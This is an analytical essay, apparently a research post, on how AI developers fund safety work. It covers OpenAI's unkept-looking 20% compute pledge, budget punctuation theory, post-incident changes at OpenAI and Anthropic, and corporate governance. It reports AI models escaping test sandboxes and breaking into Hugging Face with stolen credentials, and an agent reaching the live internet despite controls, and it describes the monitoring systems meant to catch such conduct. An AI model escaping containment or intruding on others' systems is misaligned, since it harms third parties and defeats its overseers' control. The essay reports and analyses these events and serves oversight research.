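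The chance of four rounds without an incident is about 81% with the safety team and 66% without it. Managers would therefore learn little from a year without incidents about whether the team helped, and they might record its return as zero.

Other safety results can look like losses. A test that finds a dangerous ability may delay a profitable model, and the company can measure the lost revenue much more easily than the harm it avoided. Some benefits of safety work also show up in another team's results. If safety researchers make a model follow instructions more faithfully, the product team may get the credit for the extra sales.

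However, safety work can be good for business. Luan later ran Adept, which built AI agents for businesses, and told Latent Space that the company put reliability above everything else. He said that many impressive demonstrations of agents worked only about 60% of the time, which made them useless to large companies. One customer's process ended with dispatching a truck, so a mistake would waste money and a driver's time. Luan was promoting his own company, but customers probably will pay for an agent that does what they ask.

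A safety team whose work makes models more reliable could therefore show a good measured return and compete well for chips. But fixing a failure increases sales only if customers notice the failure and care about it. A company might lose hardly any sales if its model helped someone make a weapon on very rare occasions, or behaved well only while its developers were watching. If teams had to justify their compute through revenue, safety researchers would probably shift towards the problems that annoy customers, and safety's share of compute could rise while work on the worst dangers shrank.

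A small share of chips may also matter less to safety teams that mainly need people. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic told Wiblin that safety work once mostly needed theorists and policy specialists but could now use almost any skill. A drop from 33% of the chips to 12% could be harmless to a team that needs little compute, but it would immediately hinder a team that trains its own experimental models.

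Teams also compete for staff, since people familiar with Tworek's requests said that OpenAI's leaders refused him staff as well as compute. A safety team might therefore get chips but be unable to use them because it was refused the people it needs.

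## What happened to OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute for safety?

A safety team that would lose out if it had to compete for chips is better off with a promised share, provided managers keep the promise. OpenAI made the best-known such promise in July 2023, when it created its Superalignment team and pledged 20% of its compute to the problem the team was working on. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year, and people familiar with its work said it had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI says it is keeping the promise. The pledge was worded vaguely enough that both accounts can be true.

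### What OpenAI wrote

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the core technical problems of superintelligence alignment, which means getting AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intent, within four years. Just after introducing the new team, the company wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it said the same 20% would go to the problem as a whole "over the next four years".

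"Secured to date" excludes any chips OpenAI arranged to get after July 2023, but many people missed or dropped this limit. The South China Morning Post wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which sounds like a fifth of all its compute until 2027. The Decoder kept the limit, writing of 20% of "today's secured computing power". Even Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, left it out when he wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", in a post quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

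In a podcast interview with Wiblin a few weeks later, Leike specified that the promise was for 20% of all the compute OpenAI had access to at the time or had placed purchase orders for. A listener worried that this would look small once OpenAI had more chips. Leike replied that it was much more than three times OpenAI's earlier investment in alignment, and that people should compare it with that investment rather than with spending on capabilities. He also thought he could get more compute if the team had a good plan for using it.

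OpenAI promised the compute for the problem of aligning superintelligence, not only for the Superalignment team. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. Leike told Wiblin that another team might scale up a method his team had developed and use much of the compute. However, OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make models like ChatGPT safer. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike said that aligning OpenAI's current models probably already involved more than a hundred people.

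The promise was least clear about pace, and the announcement is compatible with several schedules. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips. It could reserve 20,000 of them for all four years, which comes to 80,000 chip-years (a chip-year is one chip running for a year). It could instead spread the 20% over the period, at 5% a year, by reserving 5,000 chips for four years, which comes to only 20,000 chip-years. Or it could provide almost nothing until the last year.

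### Refused requests and resignations

The main account of what the team received is *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article whose sources were about six unnamed people familiar with the team's work. All of them said the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

OpenAI gave the team far less than that in its quarterly compute budgets. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects, but executives routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn.

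The team still did some research, and in December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. One source said the shortage of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Five sources said the team's compute shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman with Sutskever's vote. Altman returned as chief executive within days, and Sutskever left the board and stopped directing the team. According to the sources, nobody else on the team had enough influence to secure compute for it. Another source, however, said the shortage had existed from the start.

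Sutskever announced his departure from OpenAI in May 2024. Leike resigned a few days later, after what he called a long disagreement with the company's leaders about its core priorities (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). He also wrote, under his own name, that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", but he gave no percentage. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company.

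Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. Kahn writes that the approach they described emphasized testing models in development much more than theories about future ones. If that was their view, they may have turned down the team's requests because they had come to prefer another kind of safety work.

### A promise that changed in the retelling

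On 22 July 2024, five US senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI still planned to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety" (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Their wording made the promise bigger by leaving out "secured to date", but also easier to keep by replacing superintelligence alignment with AI safety in general. The senators asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no.

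Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company would continue to uphold its promise over multiple years. In the letter, Kwon limited the promise to resources OpenAI "had secured" by July 2023, but added that it was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". Altman used looser wording the next day in a post quoted by NDTV, committing at least 20% of "the computing resources" to safety across the entire company.

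OpenAI had said from the beginning that many teams would contribute, so Kwon had a point. But he went further than the original wording by including all safety efforts. His version would count work on making ChatGPT refuse dangerous requests, although OpenAI had originally presented the new work as an addition to that. OpenAI could therefore meet the wider promise partly with compute it was already using.

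### One or two per cent

Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, according to a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. This is the only published estimate of the team's share. Leike complained to Murati, who reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarised the investigation on 6 April, and thezvi quotes the relevant passage in *OpenAI #16*.

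A researcher on the team told the magazine that most of the team's compute was on the "oldest cluster with the worst chips". Team members believed that OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. If they were right, the share might overstate what the team could do. For example, a team with 2% of the chips, each a third as fast as the others, would have about 0.7% of the processing power.

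The New Yorker and Fortune accounts agree, but they may not be independent. The team was small, so some of the same people may have talked to both magazines. The team's share of compute must also have varied over its roughly ten months, and a range of 1% to 2% could describe an average or a particular quarter.

The figure also leaves out any compute that other teams used for superintelligence alignment. It is therefore strong evidence that the Superalignment team didn't get 20%, but weaker evidence that OpenAI as a whole broke the promise. OpenAI could show how much the other teams used, but Kwon didn't give that number when he answered the senators about the promise.

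### Twenty per cent of a small number

OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute it had secured by July 2023. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of that year, 103,000 H100-equivalents, is a rough stand-in. Twenty per cent of that is 20,600. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 17 times as much compute, and 20,600 H100-equivalents was 1.2% of the total, or between 0.9% and 1.6% across Epoch's range of estimates. If OpenAI spread the 20% evenly over four years, work on the team's problem would get 5,150 H100-equivalents at a time, or 0.3% of the end-of-2025 total.

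Any promise of a fixed amount based on a past total becomes a smaller share as the total grows. OpenAI's compute doubled about every six months over those two years, so the promised share would have fallen from 20% to 10% after half a year, 5% after a year and 1.25% after two years, without any manager deciding to cut it.

The stand-in of 103,000 H100-equivalents could be too high or too low. OpenAI was adding chips in the second half of 2023, so it probably had fewer running when it made the promise. But Leike also counted purchase orders, and chips ordered but not yet delivered could raise the total considerably. The table shows how much compute the promise would amount to if orders had doubled the total, or if OpenAI had already secured everything it was using at the end of 2024.

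| Compute secured by July 2023 (H100-equivalents) | 20% for all four years | Share of end-2025 compute | 20% spread over four years | Share of end-2025 compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 103,000 | 20,600 | 1.2% | 5,150 | 0.3% |
| 206,000 | 41,200 | 2.4% | 10,300 | 0.6% |
| 386,000 | 77,200 | 4.4% | 19,300 | 1.1% |

Even in the most generous case, the promise covers less than 5% of the 1.74 million H100-equivalents OpenAI had at the end of 2025. It would cover 20% only if OpenAI had already secured all of that compute by mid-2023.

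The New Yorker put the potential value of the promised compute at more than a billion dollars, which hints at which version of the promise people had in mind. Reserving 20,600 H100-equivalents for four years takes about 720 million chip-hours, which would cost between $1.1 billion and $2.2 billion at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Spreading the 20% over the four years would cost a quarter of that. The magazine's figure therefore fits either a fifth of the chips for the whole period or a smaller fraction of a much larger number of chips on order.

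The reported 1–2% would have been about 1,000 to 2,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, which is at most a tenth of 20,600 and two-fifths of 5,150. The team seems to have been behind even the slowest steady schedule. It would have been on track only if the plan was to deliver most of the compute later.

OpenAI could still easily carry out such a plan. The four years don't end until July 2027, and OpenAI's compute has grown so much that the amount is now small. The chips it had at the end of 2025 could supply all the compute in the spread-out version in about four days. If 20% were reserved for all four years, they would need about 17 days.

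OpenAI may already have passed the promised amount if all safety work counts. If it spent 6% of its research compute on safety, the share Anthropic reported for one week in July 2026, and research used half of its total compute, safety work would have had about 52,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is two and a half times the 20,600 calculated above. OpenAI has not published a safety share, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a company could meet the literal terms of its promise while its safety researchers were short of chips.

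### Little to bargain with

If the team had asked for 3,000 more chips in January 2024 and cited the promise, an executive could have replied that most of the compute would come in 2026 or 2027, or that other teams' work counted towards the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said the team never received clear metrics for calculating the 20%, so it would have struggled to prove the executive wrong.

In its announcement, OpenAI didn't name an auditor or give a date for reporting progress. Leike told Filan that if the team missed its four-year research goal, it would have to tell the public. OpenAI made no similar commitment to report how much compute it had provided.

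That left publicity as the main way to enforce the promise, but speaking out was risky for the people who knew the facts. Kahn reports that under OpenAI's separation agreements, departing employees could lose their vested equity if they criticised the company. Altman said OpenAI had never used this clause and was changing the paperwork. Before that change, a researcher who revealed the team's compute share might have expected to lose a large part of their savings.

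### Did the promise affect the budget?

The reported figures don't fit the idea that the promised share worked as a ceiling, with executives refusing any request that would take safety above it. A 20% ceiling has no effect on a team with 1–2%, and even the spread-out version of the promise, 5,150 H100-equivalents, was well above what the team seems to have had. Leike also saw the promise as a minimum, since he expected to be able to ask for more. None of the accounts describes an executive refusing chips because the team had used up its 20%.

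The promise might instead have worked as an anchor, a number that pulls later decisions towards it. It clearly did not bring the team's budget close to 20%, but its effect depends on what the team would have had without it, which nobody has reported. If the team would have had 0.3% of OpenAI's compute and the promise raised that to 1.5%, its budget grew fivefold. The promise had no effect on the budget if the team would have had 1.5% anyway.

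The timing the sources described suggests that the promise did little by itself to secure compute for the team. Its wording was the same before and after November 2023, but five sources said compute became harder to get once Sutskever had lost his influence. Having a well-connected leader seems to have helped the team more than the public commitment did. The evidence is imperfect, because the failed attempt to remove Altman may have turned other executives against the team, and one source said the shortage had existed all along.

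Murati's reported remark, if accurate, is the best evidence that the promise never guided the budget. It would also make this a poor example of budget inertia. If the executives never thought 20% was realistic, the gap between 20% and 2% shows how far OpenAI's announcement was from its plans, but is little evidence of how quickly it could have moved chips.

The promise probably affected staff. Leike told the New Yorker that the team was "a pretty effective retention tool", and OpenAI used the announcement to recruit machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment. Some of them may have chosen the job because they expected plenty of compute. OpenAI could settle whether the promise also raised spending by publishing its quarterly allocations for alignment research from early 2023 to mid-2024, with the work of other teams listed separately.

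## Do safety incidents change budgets, and do the changes last?

OpenAI's public promise seems to have done little by itself to get its Superalignment team more chips. An accident may have more effect. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training and expanded monitoring of its models. Its research chief said it also moved compute from training to safety work. This may fit a theory from political science that budgets barely change for years and then jump.

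### Long calm and sudden jumps

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out the theory in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They called the pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from palaeontology for species that hardly change for long periods and then change quickly. They attributed it to limited attention: a legislature or an executive team can deal with only a few problems at a time and leaves the rest to specialists, who keep roughly last year's budget. Warnings have little effect until a disaster or a new leader puts the problem on the agenda. The budget then changes a lot at once, partly to make up for the years when nobody adjusted it.

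Suppose a developer's managers would raise safety's share of compute from 5% by one percentage point a year if they reviewed it annually. Other business keeps them from reviewing it until the share is more than six points below what they would choose. The share then stays at 5% for six years and jumps to 12% in the seventh, whereas in the partial-adjustment model it would rise a little every year. Depending on which years an observer saw, the budget could look frozen or perfectly flexible.

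Jones, Baumgartner and James True tested the idea in *Policy Punctuations* (1998) by looking at yearly percentage changes in US federal budget authority (permission to commit money) from 1947 to 1995, sorted by purpose and adjusted for inflation. Compared with a bell curve, far more of the changes were tiny or huge, and relatively few were moderate. The changes would roughly follow a bell curve if budgets responded to many small, independent influences.

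Statisticians measure this shape with kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are more common. If 90 of 100 yearly changes are rises or cuts of 1% and the other ten are rises or cuts of 20%, with rises and cuts equally common, the kurtosis is about 9.6. In a bell curve with the same overall spread, only 12 of the 100 changes would be within 1% of zero, and about one change in 570 would be 20% or more.

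High kurtosis doesn't prove that attention caused the jumps. If half of a government's programmes have budgets that typically vary by 1% a year, and the other half have budgets that vary by 10%, the pooled changes have a kurtosis of nearly 6, even if each programme's changes follow a bell curve. High kurtosis is very common in public budgets, though. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones and colleagues, 2009) found it in several Western democracies, both presidential and parliamentary. In most of them, increases were more punctuated than cuts. Part of this difference may be arithmetic, since a budget can triple in a year but can't fall by more than 100%.

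No AI developer has published enough yearly budgets to draw such a curve. Outsiders can only track how much resources changed after particular incidents.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI models being tested for offensive hacking skills escaped their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

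OpenAI's executives may have been warned. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review interview with research chief Mark Chen, mentions a New York Times report that employees had told executives months earlier that OpenAI was not monitoring its models properly during training. If the report is right, the breach changed what executives focused on more than the information available to them, as Baumgartner and Jones would expect.

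But a breach is also new evidence, and even managers with unlimited attention would respond to it. Suppose they thought the yearly chance of a serious breach was equally likely to be 2% or 20%. One breach in a year should raise their average estimate from 11% to about 18%, and that increase alone might justify a bigger safety budget. The employees' warnings support the attention theory, though executives may have heard them and honestly disagreed.

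### What OpenAI moved

On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that ran code during training, then restored it with restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It attributes the slowdown to the breach and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. The evidence about Astra would probably have caused some delay even without the breach.

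The evidence about Astra led to tighter restrictions on 7 August. In the following week, the number of GPUs (AI chips) assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The rise offset about 85% of the fall. By these figures, Astra-class models' share of the GPUs dropped from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total number of GPUs fell by only a little over 2%.

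The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* concludes that the compute "moved rather than stopped". That is right for this one week and these workloads, but the figures are broken down by model and show little about what the chips were used for. OpenAI says most of the Astra compute between 20 July and 6 August went to testing safety and security improvements. Some of the 59.2% may therefore have been safety work, and OpenAI doesn't say how much of the extra compute for other models went to safety.

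OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", or about 20 extra chips for every 100 running a monitored model. In August OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, if the model was at least as capable as its earlier Sol model, and for every other use of Astra with tools. This figure is unrelated to OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% of all the compute it had secured.

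According to *Media Monitor*'s paraphrase, Chen told MIT Technology Review in September that OpenAI had shifted between 5% and 10% of its computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring. If he meant all of OpenAI's compute, and the total matched Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025, the shift would be 87,000 to 174,000 H100-equivalents, at least four times the 20,600 that the 2023 promise might have reserved. If he meant only research compute, and research still had about half the total, the shift would be half as large.

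| Figure | What it is a percentage of |
|---|---|
| About 20% for monitoring | The inference compute that OpenAI monitors |
| 5–10% moved to safety | OpenAI's computing resources, either all of them or those for research |
| 59.2% fall | GPUs previously assigned to Astra-class models in the analysed reinforcement learning workloads |
| 17.2% rise | GPUs previously assigned to other models in the same workloads |
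| About 85% offset | The GPUs that Astra-class models lost |

The 20% and the 5–10% overlap, so they can't be added. If OpenAI monitored a quarter of all its compute, monitoring would take 5% of the total and could account for all of Chen's lower figure. If it monitored a tenth, monitoring would take 2%, leaving at least 3% for other safety work. Chen also described how much safety's share of compute rose, not what it rose to, so nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it went from 2% to 10% or from 10% to 18%.

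Staffing changes are harder to track. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had shifted resources towards safety, and OpenAI wrote that its new security standards took "substantial engineering work", but neither said how many engineers moved. The disputed closure of the Preparedness team in the same weeks makes it even harder to compare staff numbers before and after.

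OpenAI stopped training again in September, after an agent had reached the live internet during a training run despite the new controls. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Four months after the breach, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still described pausing training and holding back models, along with an added safety review between stages of development. This is better evidence that the changes lasted than anything from August, but it concerns procedures and includes no budget figures.

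### Research, monitoring and security

A developer that announces more safety spending could be paying for any of three activities, and their costs behave differently over time.

| Activity | What drives its cost | How it could shrink again |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research, such as finding out why models cheat | Managers' decisions about staff and experiments | Managers give the chips to other projects |
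| Monitoring of models at work | The amount of activity monitored and the cost of checking each action | Models do less, checks get cheaper, or managers exempt some uses |
| Security, such as sandboxes and access controls | A large initial effort, then upkeep and new threats | Engineers finish the initial work and leave |

The amount of activity OpenAI monitors has grown quickly. Business Today reports that by October its monitoring system covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations of frontier models, as well as employees' use of Codex, the company's coding agent. By November, OpenAI was monitoring frontier models in most internal and external settings.

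If monitoring always costs 20% of what it covers, its budget doubles whenever the monitored activity doubles, without any new decision to spend more on safety. The rate may also change. OpenAI's system starts with cheap detectors and runs more expensive AI investigators only when something looks wrong, so better-behaved models would cost less to monitor.

A rise in safety's total share of compute can hide a fall in the share for safety research. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute. Safety research gets 6, and monitoring takes another 2, equal to a fifth of the 10 units that run monitored agents. A year later the developer has 400 units, of which 160 run monitored agents, and it has doubled safety research to 12. At the same ratio, monitoring now takes 32. Safety's total share has risen from 8% to 11%, while the share for safety research has fallen from 6% to 3%.

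Monitoring spending will probably last the longest of the three as long as the rules require it, because researchers can't run a job that requires monitoring without paying for the monitor. It is also the weakest evidence that managers care more about safety than before, because a company that expands its use of risky agents tenfold will report a tenfold rise in monitoring even if its managers' priorities haven't changed.

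### Anthropic's transfers began before its incidents

On 31 August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentioned the move while covering incidents that Anthropic had reported on 30 July, in which Claude models got into three organisations' systems during tests, so readers could easily take the move for a response to the incidents.

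But Fortune (2026) reports that the transfers started in April. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to the security team's view that the Mythos model had become attractive to well-resourced attackers and that the company's use of agents had outgrown the old controls. Some researchers also temporarily left pretraining and reinforcement learning, and product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before its members returned to their old work, and most teams had met them by early summer. Many of the 150 were therefore probably back in their old jobs before the July incidents came to light.

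Managers can evidently reassign people based on a forecast, without waiting for an accident. The episode also shows that it would be misleading to count the 150 as a lasting addition to safety staff.

After the July incidents, Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By the end of August it had restarted the evaluations and most of the training, with new monitoring that stayed in place. Roughly the same thing happened at OpenAI.

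### The announcement of 30 November

Anthropic's next changes were larger. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference. More than 100 others, including senior technical leaders, were now joining them.

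A hundred people is only about 2% of Anthropic's staff, but it is enough to nearly double the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai counted there in March, a count Anthropic called far too low. A lasting move of this size would matter more than the delay, since safety teams often need people before they can use more chips. The April transfers had exit criteria, and it matters a great deal whether the new ones do too.

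Amodei wrote that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He described it as a proactive step to meet a higher standard. The July incidents may still have influenced him, since Anthropic wrote in August that they had made better security more urgent than it previously believed. But the company had made a similar effort in April without an incident to prompt it, so his account is credible, and the delay is poor evidence that accidents change budgets.

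The decision was also made before the headlines appeared. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a pretraining delay of more than a month. The prospectus and the essay probably reflect the same response, so counting them separately would count it twice.

The same blogger argues that outsiders can't check the delay, because they never saw the original schedule, but accepts that the schedule changed somehow, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Even a real delay needn't leave chips idle, as OpenAI's August figures show. Its effect on the budget depends on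 whether the chips meant for pretraining went to safety experiments, customers or other capability research.

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial when leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, adds that he would extend the delay if safety progress fell short. It also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, six weeks of work produces about as much progress as twelve weeks did the year before, although the delay stopped only pretraining. Scripps News reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei described the delays as costly.

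*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports a third measure, a 14-day wait after Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier". During the wait, nobody may use the model for research that would make future models more capable, but safety, security and alignment teams can use it once Anthropic has cleared it for internal work. The rule gives safety researchers a head start but does not give them any more chips. If the company trained four such models a year, capability researchers would go without the newest one for 56 days, or 15% of the year, though they could keep using its predecessor.

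*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents these steps as a demonstration of the legislation Amodei wants, which includes a compulsory wait that Mathur puts at 60 to 90 days. He therefore had a political reason to publicise the steps, which doesn't make them less real but may affect how long they last. If Congress passes such a law, the wait will become permanent and longer. If it doesn't, Anthropic can end what it calls an experiment at any time.

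### Safety at NASA after Challenger

Theories differ on what follows a jump in public attention. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an issue-attention cycle, in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, realises how much a solution would cost and gradually loses interest. Baumgartner and Jones put more weight on the institutions that people create while attention is high, such as a new agency or rule, which can last long after the public loses interest.

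NASA's space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. NASA stopped flights for 32 months, redesigned the booster rockets and created a headquarters safety office whose chief reported to the head of the agency. The shuttle fleet then completed 87 missions before Columbia broke apart in February 2003, killing another seven astronauts.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report (2003), the shuttle programme's workforce fell by 42%, from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002, and its budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power over roughly the same period. These totals include ordinary operations as well as safety. The shuttle also flew less often, five times in 2002 compared with seven in 1993, so staff per flight fell by less, about 19%.

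Spending on safety upgrades is a closer measure. After a short circuit during a 1999 launch exposed damaged wiring, NASA stopped cutting shuttle staff and planned a series of upgrades. Within about two years, it had cut the five-year plan for shuttle upgrades by roughly a third.

The safety office lasted longer than the budget. But the board found that safety staff relied on the programmes they were supposed to check for their funding, so the office's survival was weak evidence of what it could do. An AI developer could likewise keep its safety reviews and monitoring rules while the research teams supporting them shrank.

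NASA's managers faced federal budget cuts and the rising cost of a space station, and each successful flight made the old precautions look more excessive. AI developers are much richer and growing, so they could cut a safety team's share of spending without cutting its budget. Unlike the shuttle program, they also compete with one another, and a rival's new model could end a period of caution within months.

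### Telling a lasting change from a spike

Suppose an incident raises the safety share of a developer's research compute from 5% to 12%. The share could then stay at 12%, or half of the increase could disappear every six months.

| Time after the increase | Lasting change | Fading change |
|---|---|---|
| On the day | 12% | 12% |
| 3 months | 12% | 9.9% |
| 12 months | 12% | 6.8% |
| 24 months | 12% | 5.4% |

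An announcement on the first day is the same in both cases. At three months the gap is only about two points, which is smaller than the error a different counting rule could cause. A year of figures under one definition would distinguish the cases quite well.

Several repeated measurements would help, and developers could publish all of them without revealing what their experiments are about:

- The share of research compute used for safety research alone, averaged over each quarter, so that a single large experiment can't distort it.
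- The compute used for monitoring, next to the compute it monitors.
- How many of the transferred staff still do safety work after 6, 12 and 24 months, and whether their old teams have hired replacements.
- Safety's share of newly delivered chips, which would show what managers want before old allocations have caught up.
- The planned start dates of large training runs, lodged with an outside evaluator in advance and later compared with the actual ones.

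The safety share that Anthropic published for one week in July could be the baseline for its later figures, because that week preceded both the company's disclosure of its incidents and the transfers announced in November. OpenAI has not published a baseline, so even a perfect record of its safety spending from now on would leave the size of the first increase uncertain.

Attributing a lasting rise to the incidents would be harder still. Researchers would normally compare developers that had an accident with similar ones that did not, but KTVU's list of incidents disclosed between July and September includes Google and Meta as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. They may have to rely instead on the timing of changes within each company. If safety's share jumped in the weeks after each developer discovered its own incident, and those weeks differed between developers, the incidents would be a more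 likely cause than an industry-wide change of mood.

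## How do control and sources of revenue change the pattern?

An increase in safety spending after an accident lasts only if nobody with the power to reverse it wants to. The temptation to reverse it depends on how much the company could earn by using its chips for other work. Developers differ in who holds that power and in how much they could earn.

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies that must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Each has a second body to guard that purpose. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and OpenAI's is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation.

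| Developer | Who can overrule its chief on budgets | Who pays for compute | How directly extra chips earn revenue | What it must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board; the trust elects four of seven directors, and the founders control the vote for the other three | Customers, investors and suppliers | Very directly, because most revenue depends on use | Quarterly accounts and major contracts, but no safety share |
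| OpenAI | The board, which the foundation appoints | Customers and investors | Less directly, because many users pay nothing or a flat fee | No public accounts until it lists |
| Google DeepMind | The management and board of its parent, Alphabet | Alphabet | Indirectly, through search, advertising and cloud services | Alphabet's accounts, without DeepMind's compute |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta and holds most of its votes | Meta | Indirectly, through advertising | Meta's accounts, without the lab's compute |
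| SpaceXAI | In practice nobody but Elon Musk, who runs and controls SpaceX | SpaceX and the rivals that rent its chips | Directly, if it rents them out | SpaceX's accounts and major contracts |
| Z.ai and MiniMax | Their boards | Mostly investors | Fairly directly at MiniMax, less so at Z.ai | Accounts, including research spending |
| Safe Superintelligence | Not public | Investors | Not at all, because it has no product | Very little |

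### Anthropic's founders and trust

Public investors in Anthropic hold Class A shares, with one vote each. The trust holds Class T shares, which elect and remove a majority of the directors but generally have no vote on other shareholder matters. Founder LLC holds the only Class F share, which always carries 50.1% of the vote on those other matters, including the remaining board seats. The seven co-founders have equal votes in Founder LLC, so any four of them can decide how it votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If they can't reach a majority, the Class F vote generally follows the Class A vote, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

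Two other share classes have little voting power. Class N, which goes mainly to business partners such as Amazon and Google, has no general vote. According to thezvi, Class E gives employees votes on a few special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

None of these shareholders can order Anthropic to move chips to a safety team. Libnanews reports that under the final prospectus the trust appoints and advises but doesn't set strategy or run daily operations. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei either. If the trustees thought safety was getting too little compute, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the new directors could then impose a budget or appoint a new chief executive.

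That is a slow way to control something Anthropic's staff discuss daily. The trustees would also have to know that the safety share had fallen. The board's safety and risk committee has two members, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story. It is not public whether the committee regularly sees how Anthropic divides its compute.

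The trust appointed Narasimhan to the board in April 2026, which gave its appointees a majority, as the business ethicist Kingston notes. Nobody has publicly reported the trust removing a director, or the trust or the founders using their votes to change a budget.

The trust's power also has limits that outsiders couldn't see for years. An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, complained that stockholders could apparently overrule the trust under terms that hadn't been published. thezvi concludes from the registration document that the founders and employees together can still overrule it. He expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, and thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety.

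If he is right, Anthropic's structure protects the founders' preferences, whatever they are. Those preferences may well favour safety. Financial Express reports that the seven include Christopher Olah, who leads research on what happens inside models, and Tom Brown, the chief compute officer. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly found chips harder to get after its best-connected leader lost influence, whereas at Anthropic a safety researcher has the same vote in Founder LLC as the chief executive.

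But the same structure would let the founders cut safety spending over shareholders' objections. They own only about 10% of the company, so outside shareholders would lose about $900 million of every $1 billion in profit the founders gave up, whether for safety or for a bigger training run.

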